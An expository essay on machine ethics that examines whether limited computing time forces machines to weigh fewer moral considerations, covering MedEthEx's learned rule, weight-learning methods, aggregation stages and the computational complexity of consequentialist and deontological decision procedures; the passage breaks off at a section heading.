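# Limits on weighing many moral considerations in machine decisions made under time pressure

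## The claim and the concepts it needs

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy that studies how to build machines whose decisions take account of right and wrong. Its usual examples are machines that act directly on people, such as automated cars, surgical robots and care robots. Some of these machines have very little time to act. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, a 2022 workshop paper, mention cars avoiding a collision and robotic surgeons operating on critical-care patients as cases where a slow moral decision could do great harm. As sensors improve, machines can also take in more facts that might matter morally. Some people conclude that a machine with so little time needs a limit on both the moral considerations it weighs and the computation it uses to weigh them.

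Suppose an automated car is driving through a town at 50 kilometres an hour when a pallet slides off the lorry in front and lands 20 metres ahead. The car will reach the pallet in just under 1.5 seconds, and the steering needs nearly half a second to take effect, so the software has about one second to choose. It can either brake in its lane and hit the pallet, which endangers the passenger, or brake and steer onto the edge of the pavement, where a pedestrian is walking.

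### The argument in four steps

The argument uses three terms. A moral feature is a fact about a situation that counts for or against an action, such as the number of people at risk. A weighting function is a rule that turns an option's moral features into one score or ranking. For example, a manoeuvre might lose ten points for each person it endangers and five more if that person is outside the car. The time budget is the time between sensing a situation and the last moment when an action can still change the outcome, which for the car is about one second.

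1. Better sensing gives the machine more moral features.
2. The machine must weigh every moral feature it has, and weighing takes computation.
3. The situation fixes the time budget.
4. Therefore the number of moral features that the machine weighs, and the computation it spends on them, must be limited.

Read literally, the conclusion is close to trivial. Any machine can carry out only a finite number of steps in a second, so some ceiling always exists. The interesting version is that the ceiling is low enough to matter, meaning that the machine would have to leave out moral features that could have changed its choice. Steps 1 to 3 don't establish that. It depends on how quickly the work grows as features come in, and on how much of the work has to happen inside the time budget. (Step 3 is also a little too strong. A car that starts braking while its software is still computing gains some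 time.)

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that limited computing power belongs in the theory of rational choice goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Economists of his day described an "economic man" who knows his surroundings well, has stable preferences and can calculate which of his options ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) objected that there was no evidence that people make such calculations in complex choices. He proposed treating limits on computation as constraints on rational choice, much as an animal's top speed constrains what it can do, an approach later called bounded rationality. In chess, he roughly estimated, sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. He tried a simpler procedure on two positions, in which the player looks for a move that leads to a clearly won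 position, checks the opponent's replies, and drops the move if one of them spoils it. He had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each position. A player who uses this procedure looks for a "good" move instead of the "best" one. Simon added that the shortcut works only if the player can recognise enough of the won positions as won.

Simon also discussed choices between things that have no common denominator, such as two jobs that differ in salary, climate and prestige. He argued that people generally have no set of weights for comparing these aspects, and that a reasonable rule is to check each aspect against its own minimum. This matters for step 4. Someone who sets a minimum for each of ten aspects of a job has given up the search for the best possible job, but still considers all ten. A machine could likewise save computation without dropping any moral features, so an argument for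 limiting computation is not yet an argument for limiting the number of moral features it considers.

Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, made an early case for limits in machine ethics. He examined proposals to constrain the behaviour of intelligent systems by giving them ethics, and identified several limitations that he regarded as inherent. Stenseke and Balkenius class his paper as an informal exploration of the limits of ethical computation, as distinct from work that analyses how many steps a moral decision takes. Reynolds (2005) had already done that kind of analysis in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, which compared the computing time that different ethical positions require. An informal argument can make a limit plausible, but a designer can't use it to estimate how many moral features a system can handle.

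### Four things that can grow

"More to consider" can mean more features to score, more interactions between features, more actions and outcomes to predict, or more human judgements needed to justify the weights. These quantities grow at very different rates.

| What grows | Count for 10 | Count for 30 | When the work happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features to score | 10 | 30 | During the emergency |
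| Interactions between pairs of features | 45 | 435 | During the emergency |
| Terms, if every group of features has its own | 1,023 | About 1.07 billion | During the emergency |
| Plans, with two choices at each step | 1,024 | About 1.07 billion | During the emergency |
| Human judgements, one for each weight | 10 to 1,023 | 30 to about 1.07 billion | Beforehand |

Suppose the car's processor carries out a billion simple operations a second, which is low for a modern car. Additive weighting multiplies each moral feature by a fixed weight and sums the results. For two manoeuvres with 1,000 features each, that takes about 4,000 operations, or four millionths of a second. The number of steps grows linearly, which means that twice as many features take twice as many steps. In the one second available, the processor could therefore weigh about 250 million features per manoeuvre. No car has nearly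 that many morally relevant facts to weigh, so the argument fails for additive weighting.

An interaction occurs when the importance of one moral feature depends on another. The pedestrian's distance from the kerb, for instance, matters more if the pedestrian is facing away and can't jump aside. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, which the processor can work through for both manoeuvres in about two milliseconds. The computation becomes too slow only if every group of features, of whatever size, has its own term in the sum. Thirty features then take about a second for a single manoeuvre, thirty-one take two seconds, and sixty take more than 36 years. This growth is exponential, meaning that each added feature multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor. A processor twice as fast could handle only one more feature in the same time. But it is far from clear that morality needs a term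 for every group. A designer who thinks most groups need no special treatment can leave them out, which reduces the number of steps accordingly.

The numbers of actions and outcomes can also grow exponentially, and this growth is harder to dismiss as artificial. The example gave the car two manoeuvres, but a real car can adjust its brakes and steering continually. If the software considers five settings every tenth of a second, there are about 9.8 million possible plans for the next second and about 95 trillion for the next two. Other road users may react to each plan in several ways, which multiplies the outcomes again. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) observe that machine ethics has traditionally judged one action at a time, and they extend such judgements to whole plans. The work of moral evaluation then grows with the number of plans. Ethics doesn't cause this growth, because a car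 that aimed only to avoid hitting things would face the same 95 trillion plans. An extra moral feature adds a little work to the evaluation of each plan but no plans.

Somebody also has to justify the weights. An additive function of ten features needs ten weights, and a function with a term for every group of those features needs 1,023. At ten minutes per weight, a panel of people would need under two hours for the ten and about 170 hours for the 1,023. With thirty features and a term for every group, it would need more than 20,000 years. The panel does this work before the car leaves the factory, so neither the one-second budget nor a faster processor affects how long it takes. If there is a practical reason to keep a weighting function small, it is more likely to be the limited supply of human judgement than the speed of the hardware.

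### How computer scientists describe difficulty

Computer scientists compare problems by counting steps, because the time in seconds depends on the machine. They usually count the steps for the least favourable input of a given size, which they call worst-case analysis. Finding a name in an unsorted list of 1,000 may take one look, but in the worst case it takes 1,000.

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Comparing every pair of moral features is tractable because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast general method for any NP-hard problem. One example is choosing the most useful set of supplies for an ambulance with a weight limit,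 when each item has its own weight and usefulness.

These labels describe how the work grows as the input gets larger. With ten items to choose from, the ambulance has 1,024 possible loads, and a computer can try all of them almost instantly even though the general problem is NP-hard. A tractable problem can still take too long if the input is large and time is short. A proof that some moral problem is NP-hard therefore doesn't show whether a particular car will run out of time. Stenseke and Balkenius also note that existing analyses don't agree with one another.

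The number of steps also doesn't determine when the machine has to take them. A small simulation by Stenseke and Balkenius shows why this timing matters. Their software faced ten situations, each with a set of possible actions. The consequences of these actions had random values between −40 and +40, which the software had to discover by trying the actions. One algorithm tried every action and then searched all its stored values each time a situation came up again. A second explored in the same way, but once it had found the best action, it saved a rule of the form "in this situation, do that". Over 300 decisions, both algorithms converged on the best actions, but the second used one twentieth of the resources the first did.

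The time budget covers only the computing between sensing and acting, and a saved rule moves most of the computing out of that interval. This is a serious gap in the four-step argument, which assumes that all weighing happens on the spot. It is less certain how far the gap extends to real emergencies. In the simulation, the same ten situations kept recurring and a bad choice did no lasting damage. A car can't test both manoeuvres on real people to learn which is worse, and its saved rules would have to fit accidents that nobody has seen before. Stenseke and Balkenius suggest that for a car with specialised sensors and training on vast amounts of data, the computing needed at the moment of a dilemma might be trivial, but they did not test this.

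### Three meanings of "harder"

Saying that a moral decision gets harder as more considerations come in can mean that it takes more computation, that the facts are more uncertain, or that there is less agreement about what is right. The four-step argument is only about computation.

Uncertainty about the facts is a problem even for a machine with unlimited computing power. The car's software may detect a dark shape on the pavement and estimate a 60 per cent chance that it is a person. According to *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, a paper on ethical reasoning in robots, the designers of a whole series of proposed systems skipped this difficulty by assuming that the robot would already have the relevant facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. A sensor measures distances and shapes, and another process has to turn these into moral features. That complicates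 step 1. Better sensing may well produce a longer list of moral features, each with its own margin of error. But an additional fact may also make the decision much easier, for example if a sharper image shows that the dark shape is a bin and the pavement is empty.

People can disagree about what a machine should do even when the facts are certain and the computation is tiny. Suppose it is certain that one manoeuvre would leave one person paralysed and that the other would break three people's wrists. A pocket calculator could compare the two scores, but people would still disagree about whether one grave harm outweighs several lesser ones, and faster computing would not settle which weights the designer should enter. The philosopher Colin Allen (2010), in *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems*, traced many of the limitations of artificial systems in ethically charged situations to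 our poor understanding of what makes people moral agents, and described the state of that understanding as "Lots of theories, no consensus." Fisher, List and colleagues, in *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a research seminar, similarly distinguish the philosophers' task of putting ethics into a form that a machine can use from the computer scientists' and roboticists' task of implementing it.

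A machine's bad moral decision is therefore evidence for the four-step argument only if a shortage of computing time caused it. If the designers gave the passenger's safety far more weight than the public would accept, the car would steer towards the pedestrian even with an hour to compute.

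## A medical machine with three duties: how weights and priorities are encoded

MedEthEx is an early program that gives ethical advice to health workers. The computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built it in the mid-2000s for a single kind of dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has refused it, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. This decision has no one-second time budget, unlike those involving the car and the pallet. But the designers published the scores and the rule that the program learned, so anyone can check by hand how a few numbers encode a moral priority.

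### From Ross's duties to integer scores

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a predecessor called Jeremy, which applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The user rated how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, from +2 to −2, and how likely this was. The program multiplied each rating by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the likelihood, and added the results. Anderson and colleagues rejected the theory because it can permit killing one person to save five.

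Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties, none of them absolute. He listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, justice, doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and improving oneself. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning that a person should try to satisfy it but a stronger duty can override it. Ross gave no method for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, beyond consulting one's intuition. The researchers thought relying on intuition would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, so they set out to extract a method from cases on which ethicists agree.

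When a patient refuses treatment, MedEthEx considers three duties from a list by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy. It gives each possible action an integer for each duty. On harm, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to severe harm that was preventable. The scale for benefit works the same way for the patient's quality of life. On autonomy, trying again to change the patient's mind scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes the decision is fully autonomous, and +1 otherwise. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

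These scales allow only 18 cases. A refusal can risk no, some or severe harm, it can reduce the patient's quality of life not at all, somewhat or a lot, and it can be fully autonomous or not. The designers trained the program on four of the 18. The scores below are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| The refusal | Try again | Accept | Agreed answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
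| A drug that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because the patient has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth from the face, apparently out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

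The program learned its rule by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules consistent with a set of examples. For every case it subtracts one action's scores from the other's. With the antibiotic, accepting minus trying again gives −4 on harm, −4 on benefit and +3 on autonomy. The program then looks for a set of clauses, each consisting of minimum differences, such that every right answer meets at least one clause and no wrong answer meets any. It found four. One action is preferable to another if any of these holds:

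- it leads by at least 3 on autonomy;
- it trails by at most 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy;
- it leads by at least 1 on harm and trails by at most 2 on autonomy;
- it leads by at least 3 on benefit and trails by at most 2 on autonomy.

For the 18 cases, this means the health worker should try again if the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or greatly reduce the patient's quality of life.

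Anderson and colleagues see the rule as support for Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, but the four training cases don't establish that by themselves. None involves harm without a loss of benefit, and all four answers are compatible with the two duties counting equally. The priority of harm came from the learning method, which favours clauses with few conditions. It happened to fit, since Anderson and colleagues report that the rule also covers the other 14 cases.

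### One case, computed twice

Suppose first that the program used additive weighting with equal weights. For the patient who refuses the antibiotic, trying again would score 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and accepting the refusal would score −2 − 2 + 2 = −2, so the program would recommend that the health worker try again, by a margin of five points.

Under the learned rule, however, accepting is preferable because it leads by 3 on autonomy, which is enough whatever the other differences are. Trying again leads by 4 on harm and 4 on benefit, but it satisfies no clause of the rule because it trails by 3 on autonomy.

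Changing the weights can't repair the sum, because no positive weights get both the antibiotic case and the chemotherapy case right. If the weights are *h* for harm, *b* for benefit and *a* for autonomy, the antibiotic case requires 3*a* to be greater than 4(*h* + *b*), so autonomy must weigh more than harm and benefit together. The chemotherapy case requires 2*a* to be less than 2(*h* + *b*), so autonomy must weigh less than harm and benefit together. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) refer to their earlier work as a formal proof that linear weights can't capture how the duties relate.

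That conclusion is true only for the scale they chose. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +7 instead of +2, weights of 6 for harm, 3 for benefit and 5 for autonomy would give the agreed answer in all 18 cases. For the antibiotic, trying again would score 13 and accepting the refusal 17. The priority of a fully autonomous refusal would then be in the scale instead of the rule, and a reader who looked only at the weights would miss it.

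The learned rule also does not quite give autonomy lexical priority, an ordering in which a lower consideration counts only when all higher ones are tied. Accepting a refusal always scores better on autonomy than trying again, so if autonomy had lexical priority, the health worker would have to accept every refusal. Under the learned rule, the worker has to accept a refusal regardless of the other duties only if it is fully autonomous. A weighted sum can also imitate true lexical priority. If differences are whole numbers no larger than 4, weights of 25, 5 and 1 are enough, because a one-point lead on the top duty adds 25 and the other two duties together can offset at most 24. With ten duties, the top weight would have to be nearly two million. The imitation also fails if someone refines the scale so that a difference of 5 is possible.

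None of this takes much computing. The learned rule requires at most 24 comparisons, counting both directions, and a weighted sum is just as quick to compute. The effort went into deciding on the scores and the right answers.

### How many judgements a rule needs

Each score runs from −2 to +2, so the difference between two actions on one duty can take nine values, from −4 to +4. With *n* duties there are 9<sup>*n*</sup> possible profiles of differences, or 729 for three duties and about 3.5 billion for ten. Judging that one action is better also settles the profile with the signs reversed, which halves the number of judgements needed. At ten minutes a judgement, a panel working nonstop would need about 60 hours for three duties and about 33,000 years for ten.

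MedEthEx avoided this partly because most of the 729 profiles can't occur when a patient refuses treatment, and partly because the program generalised. Some of its generalising is hard to dispute, since if accepting the refusal is right in one case, it is still right when the differences favour it more. But the program also extended a clause to less favourable cases as long as no known case contradicted it, which Anderson and colleagues call "somewhat speculative".

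Assumptions about structure reduce the number of judgements far more. As the car example showed, fixed weights need only one judgement per feature. For ten features, also judging the 45 pairwise interactions brings the total to 55 judgements, or roughly 9 hours of the panel's time. Twenty features have 190 pairwise interactions, which brings the total to 210 judgements and 35 hours. This reduction is legitimate only if groups of three or more features have no special effect of their own.

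GenEth, the Andersons' later program, applies the same method to other fields without a preset list of features. An ethicist enters cases and names the features that matter in each. If two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to name another feature or use a finer scale. New features therefore come from people thinking about cases, which is much slower than getting them from better sensors.

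One trial produced a rule, learned from six cases, for whether an automated system should take control from a driver. The cases yielded five features, including staying in lane, preventing a collision and preventing harm to people. With the range of values the cases required for each feature, 18,225 profiles are possible, and six judgements were too few to cover them. Under one clause of the rule, an action is preferable if it does any better than the alternative at staying in lane. Under another, it is preferable if it does any better at preventing a collision. These clauses conflict when the driver is swerving out of the lane to avoid an object and taking control would keep the car in its lane but hit the object. Taking control is then preferable under the lane clause, while leaving the driver in control is preferable under the collision clause. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a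 rule from so few cases leaves much out, and they expect further cases to refine it.

They also put 28 questions from four fields to five ethicists, who agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time; without that person the figure is 85 per cent. A majority agreed with the program on every question. But about 60 per cent of the questions were training cases, so the test largely measured whether other ethicists shared the judgements used to train the program. The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatments, although the designers of MedEthEx had chosen medicine partly because they expected more agreement there than in other areas of applied ethics.

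### Do fixed weights exist?

Everything so far assumes that people can work out how much a feature matters in some cases and then apply the result to others. Several philosophers have questioned this. *The Significance of Value Additivity* defines value as additive if the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. G. E. Moore warned in 1903 against assuming that value is additive. Tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish, and a knife and fork are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

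In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) called a common method in moral philosophy "contrast arguments". A philosopher compares two cases that differ in only one feature and, if the verdicts differ, concludes that the feature matters. To apply that conclusion to other cases, the philosopher must assume that the feature contributes the same amount everywhere, and Kagan called this assumption a fallacy.

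Cases of refused treatment seem to support him. If a refusal isn't fully autonomous and the patient loses nothing by it, the right answer is to accept it. If the same refusal also risks some preventable harm, the right answer is to try again to persuade the patient. When the refusal is fully autonomous, adding that harm doesn't change the answer. Harm and autonomy seem to interact here, but the weighted sum with the stretched autonomy scale gives exactly the same answers with a fixed weight for harm, because full autonomy outweighs the harm. So a list of verdicts can't always show whether the weights behind them are fixed.

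The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical position, holism about reasons. On this view, a fact that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count against it in another, or not count at all. A patient's fear is usually a reason not to press her, but if fear made her refuse, it is a reason to talk to her again. If reasons generally behave like this, a table of 45 interactions is no use either, because any entry may change in the next situation, and the designer must again judge profiles one at a time.

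Opponents of holism can answer that the example describes the reason too loosely. "Fear that distorts the patient's judgement" may always count in favour of another conversation. The weight can then stay fixed, but the features must be described more finely, which makes the list of them longer.

Ruth Chang, another philosopher, argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Suppose a patient can have four more months in hospital or two at home, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, one extra day in hospital ought to make that option better, and it doesn't seem to. Single scores can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is larger, and the smallest addition breaks a tie. A sceptic will say that the patient just doesn't know which option is better. Whichever explanation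 is right, a designer has to decide what the program should do with very close scores. An adviser can pass difficult decisions back to its user, as Anderson and colleagues point out, but a car with one second left doesn't have time to.

### Learning weights that change with the context

One reply to holism gives each reason a fixed starting weight, which other facts can alter. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) turns this idea into a working system. A reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. An undercutter cancels a reason, an attenuator weakens it and an amplifier strengthens it.

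Their example is a person who has promised his mother to eat a piece of cake while his hungry niece looks on. The promise (weight 2) and his own pleasure (2) favour eating it. The niece's hunger (3) and her pleasure (2) favour giving it to her, but her theft of a toy that day (3) counts against it. Eating therefore scores 4 and giving scores 2. Then the mother releases him from the promise, which cancels that reason, and the niece turns out to regret the theft, which lowers its weight from 3 to 1. Eating now scores 2 and giving scores 4. Seven fixed numbers describe every version of the story, even though the promise matters in some versions and not in others, as a holist would expect.

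Alcaraz and colleagues estimate the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with ten candidate lists of weights and scores each list by how many training cases it gets right. The algorithm is more likely to keep lists with higher scores. It also swaps parts between some lists and occasionally changes a weight at random. It repeats these steps for 100 generations.

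The researchers tested the method on artificial data. They generated a random network of considerations with known weights, drew 500 cases from it, each with five possible actions, and worked out the correct answers. Then they hid the weights, gave the algorithm 200 of the cases and tested it on the other 300. The estimated weights gave the right answer in about 90 per cent of the new cases with 50 considerations, and in well over 80 per cent with 100. At ten minutes each, 200 judgements would take a panel about 33 hours, so people could feasibly provide the judgements needed for a far larger set of considerations than MedEthEx had.

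Accuracy also stayed above 90 per cent when each training answer had a 40 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. To find out why accuracy was so high, Alcaraz and colleagues ran another experiment in which they skipped the learning and gave every consideration the same weight. This produced the right answer in 62 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the formula for combining weights. Learning the weights added only 22 to 28 percentage points. Much of the accuracy came from the network, which specifies which facts are reasons, whether they count for or against an action, and what modifies them. The algorithm started with all of this information, which ethicists would have to supply in a real application.

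So the experiment shows that the weights can be recovered from a modest number of cases if morality has this structure and somebody already knows it. It can't answer Dancy's objection, because the researchers built the structure into the data. They say the system is not yet ready for real use. The system can learn from inconsistent judgements, which GenEth's inductive logic programming can't handle, but it produces a list of numbers, whereas GenEth produces a rule that people can read and dispute.

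### Where the weighing happens

A weighting function is only one part of a moral decision. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, divide the process into three stages. In the evaluation stage, the machine identifies the morally relevant factors and scores each option. In the assessment stage, it sorts the options into permissible and impermissible. In the decision stage, it picks one of the permissible options. In MedEthEx, the scores belong to evaluation, the learned rule turns them into a recommendation, and the health worker makes the decision.

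Their example is a program that must either remove or keep a post containing "Napalm Girl", a war photograph that shows a naked child. Removing the post gets a plus for protecting children and a minus for suppressing a historical document. Keeping it gets a minus for exposing the child, a plus because the picture is in the public domain and a plus for its historical importance. If the program counts the pluses, keeping wins by two to one. If it uses only the factor that the designer has named as most decisive for each option, the result can be a tie. For example, if that factor is history for removal and nakedness for keeping, both options come out negative. The assessment stage can change the outcome again. If an option needs two pluses to be permissible, only keeping the post passes. If a single minus is a veto, neither option passes. The facts are the same in every case, and no amount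 of computation would show which rule is correct.

Baum and Slavkovik also list conditions they consider minimal for any function that combines moral values into one. One condition is that adding something morally positive must raise the total. This excludes cases where good parts make a bad whole, like the disgusting dish made of tasty ingredients. It also excludes their own rule of looking only at the decisive factor, because adding a good that isn't decisive doesn't change the score. They do allow an option to keep a separate score for each value instead of a single number, which leaves room for values with no common measure, such as dignity and truth. The machine then needs another way to choose, such as a lexical priority.

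A designer who distrusts all of these rules might ask the public instead. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to decide whom to ask, how to record their views and how to combine them.

Uncertainty adds another round of combining, and this one can use up computing time. Baum and Slavkovik define a function that scores an option under every combination of a possible context and a moral view the designer takes seriously, multiplies each score by the probability of that combination, and sums the results. With five moral views and 20 possible contexts, each option needs 100 evaluations, a trivial load for a modern processor. The number of moral views will probably stay small, but the number of contexts can double with every further thing that could be true or false about the situation.

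## Complexity analysis of finding the morally best action

The most detailed study of how much computation moral decisions require is largely about this kind of doubling. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023; journal version 2024) restates the demands of the main moral theories as precise computing problems and collects what computer scientists had proved about them. Many of the results concern consequentialism, the family of theories on which the right action is the one with the best consequences. A machine that follows such a theory has to predict outcomes and then compare them.

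### When the machine knows every outcome

Stenseke first leaves prediction out by giving the machine an oracle, an imaginary device that returns in one step how good an action's outcome would be. The simplest program queries the oracle about each action in turn and stores the best one so far. That takes three instructions plus five for each action, or 103 for twenty actions. If an outcome has several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, and they are added together, the number of steps is roughly the number of actions times the number of values. Twenty actions with fifty values take about 1,000 steps, or a millionth of a second on the processor from the car example.

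The work grows much faster once the machine can take several actions. Suppose a medical robot at a crashed car can put out a small fire, fit a collar to the driver's neck, pull the driver out and call for help. The value of a combination may differ from the sum of its actions' values, since pulling the driver out is much safer with a collar than without one. So the robot has to ask the oracle about every possible set of actions, and four actions form 15 sets. The order can matter too, because a collar is of little use if the robot fits it after pulling the driver out. Counting every order of every set separately gives 64 plans.

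| Actions available | Best single action | Best plan of one or two actions, in order | Best set of any size | Best plan of any length, in order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

If each evaluation takes one step, the processor needs a millisecond to evaluate the million sets that can be formed from twenty actions. If the order of the actions also matters, it needs about 210 years. Limiting plans to at most four actions reduces the number of ordered plans to 123,520, which the processor can evaluate in about a tenth of a millisecond.

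These counts assume that a plan's value can't be inferred from the values of similar plans. The machine must then check every plan, because any plan it skips might be the best one. Stenseke gives the example of a salad bar with 30 ingredients. Someone who imagines one salad a second would need 34 years to consider every combination.

Most real plans aren't that erratic. If the values of the actions add up and the machine can carry out any combination, it can choose every action with a positive value, so twenty actions need twenty checks instead of a million. If actions interact, but only in pairs, the machine needs only 210 numbers for twenty actions, but finding the best set is still NP-hard in general. The car could handle pairwise interactions between moral features easily because it only had to add them up for two given manoeuvres. The medical robot has to search through all the combinations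 of its actions, which can take a lot of computation even when the interactions are only pairwise.

### When the machine has to predict

Real machines have no oracle, so they have to estimate what their actions will lead to. Stenseke's next results concern Bayesian networks, a common tool for this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which events directly affect the probability of which others. His example is based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The network has eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the operators are stressed, whether a trolley has run away and whether someone pulls the lever. Eight variables can combine in 256 ways, but the network needs only 22 probabilities because each variable depends directly on only a few others. A program can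 use these probabilities to calculate, for example, how likely the trolley is to head for the five people on a public holiday.

Calculating the exact probability of an outcome in a Bayesian network is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating it to a guaranteed accuracy. Some kinds of network are much easier. If the events form a chain, in which each depends only on the one before, 1,000 yes-or-no events take only about 4,000 steps. There is also a fast approximation method for networks without probabilities close to zero, but this restriction limits its use in ethics, because some of the worst outcomes, such as hitting a child on a motorway, are very unlikely.

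Stenseke warns that simplifying the network to make it tractable may get the causes wrong, and this happens in his own trolley example. The trolley's direction depends directly only on the lever, so if nobody pulls the lever, the five people are in the same danger whether or not a trolley has run away. Correcting this requires two more links, which raise the number of probabilities from 22 to 26.

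Prediction is harder still when the machine sees only part of the situation and its actions affect what it will see next. For example, a car may be approaching a parked van that could be hiding a child. Slowing down makes a collision less harmful and gives the car more time to look. Computer scientists model such cases as partially observable Markov decision processes. A solution is a policy, which prescribes an action for every possible series of observations. If the car makes five successive choices between two actions and gets one of two possible observations after each choice, it has 31 possible decision points, so there are 2<sup>31</sup> policies, or about 2.1 billion. With ten choices, the number of policies has 308 digits.

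Good methods avoid checking every policy one by one, but the problem is still PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and all of them are also NP-hard.

If the machine has to do as well as possible over an unlimited future, the problem is undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case, however long it runs. This result depends heavily on the unlimited future. If each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, the steps after the first 100 together make up less than 0.003 per cent of the highest possible total, so a program can ignore them and still get very close to the best policy. But this discounting is a moral choice, because it makes the suffering of later people count for less.

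Other people complicate prediction further because they make predictions too. Another driver's actions depend partly on what that driver expects the car to do, which depends on what the driver thinks the car expects, and so on. In one model that Stenseke describes, considering four possible types of agent at four levels of this reasoning requires solving 256 partially observable problems. People seem to stop much earlier, at an average of 1.5 levels in one analysis of experimental games.

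A convention can remove the need for agents to model each other's minds. When two drivers meet at a junction with traffic lights, each does best by obeying the lights as long as the other does. Finding some convention of this kind is tractable for games with any number of players, but finding the one with the highest total benefit is NP-hard in nearly every class of compactly described games that researchers have examined. Legislators can look for a good convention in advance, without the time limit a car faces.

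### Do duties take less computing than outcomes?

Deontological theories judge an action by whether it conforms to duties or rules, and many researchers in machine ethics expect this to take less computing than weighing outcomes. A machine with a stored rule for every situation could act in a single step, but the list of rules would be enormous, since 40 yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a trillion ways. The machine could instead use a short list of general rules, but it would then have to work out which ones apply.

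Formal studies disagree about how ethical theories compare in the computation they require. Reynolds defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each of three ethical positions and analysed the time needed to check it. Hedonism took the least time, while consequentialism and deontology belonged to equivalent complexity classes. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel analysed whole plans instead in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019; longer journal version 2020). According to Stenseke, they found that a program can check a plan against two kinds of deontology in linear time, whereas checking it against utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete. Checking it against principles about avoiding harm falls in between and is co-NP-complete, which means that a counterexample can quickly show that a plan violates the principles, but nobody knows a fast general way to confirm that a plan satisfies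 them.

The gap within the second study makes sense because the principles require the program to check different things. To find out whether a plan contains a forbidden action, the program only has to read the plan once. Under utilitarianism, a plan is permissible only if no other plan would have had a better outcome. The program therefore has to consider the alternatives, and 20 actions can form more than six billion billion plans. To apply a principle against causing harm, the program has to consider what would have happened if the machine had left out some of its actions, and a plan with 20 actions has about a million shorter versions.

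Reynolds compared ways of judging single actions rather than plans, and much of the computational gap between utilitarianism and deontology disappears in that case. Each of twenty single actions has only nineteen alternatives, so utilitarianism loses its main source of computation. Some duties also take more computation to check than looking up whether an action is forbidden. Stenseke's example is the Golden Rule, under which people should treat others as they would like to be treated. A machine that checks ten actions against 20 preferences of its own makes 200 checks. Checking them against 20 preferences of each of 50 other people takes 10,000. A utilitarian machine that scores the same actions on the same people's preferences also needs about 10,000 steps. The findings of Reynolds and of Lindner and colleagues can both be correct, because the studies examined different tasks and used different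 definitions of deontology.

Deontology also requires much more computation if the machine has to deduce its duties from general norms. Researchers have built formal languages for this, called deontic logics, with symbols for "obligatory" and "permitted". Many of them build on logics in which checking whether a formula is valid is PSPACE-complete. Stenseke mentions one tractable deontic logic, but it can express little more than simple facts, their negations, and obligations and permissions about them.

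The name of a moral theory doesn't determine which procedure a machine must use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes consequentializing, a technique for taking a theory that isn't consequentialist and constructing a ranking of outcomes that yields the same, or nearly the same, verdicts. For a theory that forbids lying, the ranking could place every outcome in which the agent has lied below every outcome in which it hasn't. One program could then search all possible plans for the highest-ranked outcome, while another could check a proposed plan for lies. Both would reject the lies, but the search would take far more computation.

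### "Perfect moral machines are impossible"

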